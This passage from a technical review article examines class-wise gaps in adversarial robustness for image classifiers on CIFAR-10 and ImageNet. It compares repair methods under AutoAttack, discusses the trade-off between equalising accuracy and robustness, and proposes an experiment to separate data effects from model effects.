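The table shows these methods' results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The last column is calculated from the other two, since every class has the same number of test images. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack. The last three rows are from Jin and colleagues and include their retest of the older method.

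| Repair method | Starting point | Average robust accuracy | Worst class | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-optimal distribution | Basic, ResNet-18 | 47.0% to 46.6% | 18.8% to 32.3% | 50.1% to 48.2% |
| Class-optimal distribution | Basic, WideResNet-34-10 | 47.5% to 50.2% | 22.3% to 33.4% | 50.3% to 52.0% |
| Confusion matrix | TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 52.5% to 53.5% | 23.2% to 36.3% | 55.8% to 55.4% |
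| Confusion matrix | TRADES with weight perturbation, WideResNet-34-10 | 56.2% to 54.7% | 25.8% to 37.0% | 59.6% to 56.6% |
| More weight and larger changes (Xu and colleagues) | TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 52.5% to 50.0% | 23.2% to 35.4% | 55.8% to 51.6% |

The worst class gained 11 to 14 points in every row, far more than sampling error with 1,000 images per class. So the data did not make its original level of weakness unavoidable. The average over the other nine classes fell by between 0 and 4.2 points. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* reports that cat and deer improved most under projected gradient descent, while some of the strongest classes lost a little. Averages over nine classes can hide such losses. They also leave out whichever class is weakest, which may be a different class before and after the repair.

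In two rows, the repair lowered the average only slightly or raised it, which supports the view that the weakness comes from the model. But the WideResNet in the second row had a low average to begin with. With basic adversarial training, it was only half a point better than the much smaller ResNet-18, so it may not have been trained as well as it could have been. The third row compares a finished network with one that had two further rounds of training. A fairer comparison would give the original network two more rounds of TRADES.

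The data view persists partly because none of these repairs closed the gap between the average and the worst class. On the ResNet-18, the gap fell from 28 to 14 points. With the confusion-matrix method, it fell from 29 to 17 points and from 30 to 18. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* also found a strong and a weak cluster of classes under every training method it tested, although the repair brought the clusters closer together.

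Results on datasets with more classes are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-100, class-optimal distribution training raised accuracy on the worst class from 1% to 2%, a difference of one image. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the confusion-matrix method raised it from 0% to as much as 4%, or two images.

### Repairs with weaker evidence

*Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) applies label augmentation to adversarial training, adding labels for the alterations made to each training image. The label for the alteration gets 3% of the target, and the true class gets the rest. This is meant to help the network distinguish the object from the alteration.

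They tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 40 steps of projected gradient descent and a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. Average robust accuracy rose from 29.7% to 67.3%, but the standard deviation of the class error rates fell only from 15.8 to 15.3 points, a relative fall of 2.8%. The 5.73% reduction in class imbalance quoted in the abstract is for unaltered images. They give no figure for the worst class, so readers cannot tell whether any flagged class improved.

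The average itself is hard to believe, because it means the attack flipped only about 8% of the images the network had classified correctly (its clean accuracy was 73.3%). In the RobustBench comparison described earlier, one ImageNet classifier had 42.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with half that budget. The attack also left an ordinary network with 5.9% accuracy, whereas a strong attack of this size would normally leave almost none. Perhaps the extra labels made the gradients less useful to the attack. Until the network is tested with AutoAttack, this result shouldn't count as evidence for either view.

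Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, address ordinary errors. An ImageNet ResNet-50 can get every picture of one class right and only 16% of another, even with balanced training data. They build on a finding that the network's representations of pictures from hard classes are more spread out. Their method makes two changes to training:

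- It divides the class scores by a number γ that is larger for classes with larger and more varied representations, so the network needs a wider margin to reach the same loss. Specifically, γ is proportional to the cube root of the average squared length of the representation. If this average is eight times as large for one class as for another, γ is twice as large.
- It adds a penalty that pulls pictures of the same class closer together in the representation.

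They sorted the classes into thirds by accuracy. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.7% to 61.9% for the hardest third, from 84.5% to 85.9% for the easiest, and from 70.9% to 73.9% overall. On ImageNet, it rose from 56.4% to 59.6% for the hardest third and from 75.2% to 76.9% on average. Some of the hardest third's gain could come from selecting those classes using noisy results, but chance is unlikely to explain a gain of 5.2 points on CIFAR-100, where none of the 13 alternative methods they tried raised the hardest third by more than 1 point. Using the same γ for every class didn't help either, which suggests that adjusting γ for each class matters.

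No third of the classes lost accuracy, so part of the original weakness came from the training. This is good evidence that ordinary errors come at least partly from the model. But the main experiments measure clean accuracy, not robustness, so Zhu and colleagues haven't shown that the hard classes became more difficult to attack.

### When equal accuracy makes attacks easier

Improving a weak class's clean accuracy can make a classifier easier to attack overall. In *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) study a model similar to that of Xu and colleagues, with one input value and two classes whose values follow bell curves of different widths. They compare the boundary with the lowest overall clean error to one that gives both classes the same clean error.

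In the earlier numerical example, a boundary at −0.67 gives both classes a clean error of 9.1%. This boundary is closer to the easy class than the ordinary one at −0.34, whereas adversarial training moves the boundary the other way. With an attack budget of 1, equalizing clean error raises the average robust error from 25.3% to 28.6%. The hard class's robust error falls from 25.1% to 20.2%, but the easy class's rises from 25.5% to 36.9%. A repair based on clean accuracy can therefore make the class that was most accurate on ordinary images the easiest to attack.

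Tran and colleagues explain this through boundary distance. They prove that, of all boundaries between the two class centres, the one with equal error rates has the smallest average distance to the data. Moving a boundary slightly brings it closer to the points on one side and takes it further from those on the other, so the average is smallest when half the data lie on each side. If the two classes are equally common, their error rates also match there. The effect on the average can be tiny, though. In this example, it is 2.13 with equal error rates, 2.14 with ordinary training and 2.21 with adversarial training.

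The proof applies only when the classes are equally common and the protected groups are the classes themselves. It also limits how unequal the spreads can be, and this limit gets tighter as the attack budget grows. In the example, the hard class can have at most three times the spread of the easy one. Tran and colleagues report the same conflict in experiments with deep networks, but the proof doesn't cover such networks.

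The result also concerns equal clean accuracy, whereas the repairs tested with AutoAttack are meant to equalise robust accuracy. Equalising robust error in the example gives an average of 25.2%, which is 3.4 points better than equalising clean error. A developer who wants to protect a class from attackers should therefore correct its robust accuracy directly, then check every class again.

### Using a diagnosis on the next model

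The evidence supports using the weak classes found in one network as a shortlist for testing others, but not assuming that the gaps will be the same size. Cats and dogs are reasonable classes to test first in any CIFAR-10 network. A figure such as "cats are 30 points weaker than average" applies only to the network and training method that produced it, since repairing the network can halve the gap without any new images.

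Even within one network, the weakest class can depend on which images are tested. Jin and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained WideResNet and found that its weakest class on the training images was not its weakest on the test images. Repair methods that gave more weight to weak classes made the class rankings on the two sets differ more. This is another reason to test on images the network has not trained on, and to repeat the test after any repair.

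### An experiment to separate the two views

A stronger test would vary the design, the training method and the data separately. A researcher could train four network designs with three kinds of adversarial training, using five random starts for each combination, which makes 60 networks. AutoAttack would then give an attack success rate for every class in every network. The researcher could split each rate into parts:

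**success rate = overall average + class effect + network effect + interaction + sampling error**

The class effect is how much easier a class is to attack across all the networks, and the network effect is how much easier a network is to attack across all its classes. The interaction is the part of a class's weakness in one network that these two effects don't explain. Suppose attacks on one network succeed 70% of the time for cats and 40% for frogs, and attacks on another succeed 50% and 20% of the time. The gap is 30 points in both, so there is no interaction. If a third network has rates of 30% for cats and 60% for frogs, the interaction is large. On the data view, the class effect should account for most of the differences between classes, while on the model view the interaction should be large. Training each network from several random starts would show how much of the interaction is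 due to chance and how much to the design or the training method.

All 60 networks would share the same training pictures, so a large class effect could still come from a poor set of cat photographs. To check this, the researcher would repeat the experiment with new photographs of the same classes, and again with the cats among different classes. If cats stayed weak with new photographs but became strong among vehicles, the cause would be their resemblance to the original classes.

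The same figures would show how far to trust an old diagnosis when testing a new network. The network effect can be left out because it doesn't change the order of the classes within a network. The class effect's share of the remaining variance is then the expected correlation between two networks' class results. If that share were 0.8, a tester could use one network's results to decide which classes to attack first in the next, but at 0.3 the old results would help little and the tester would need to attack every class again.
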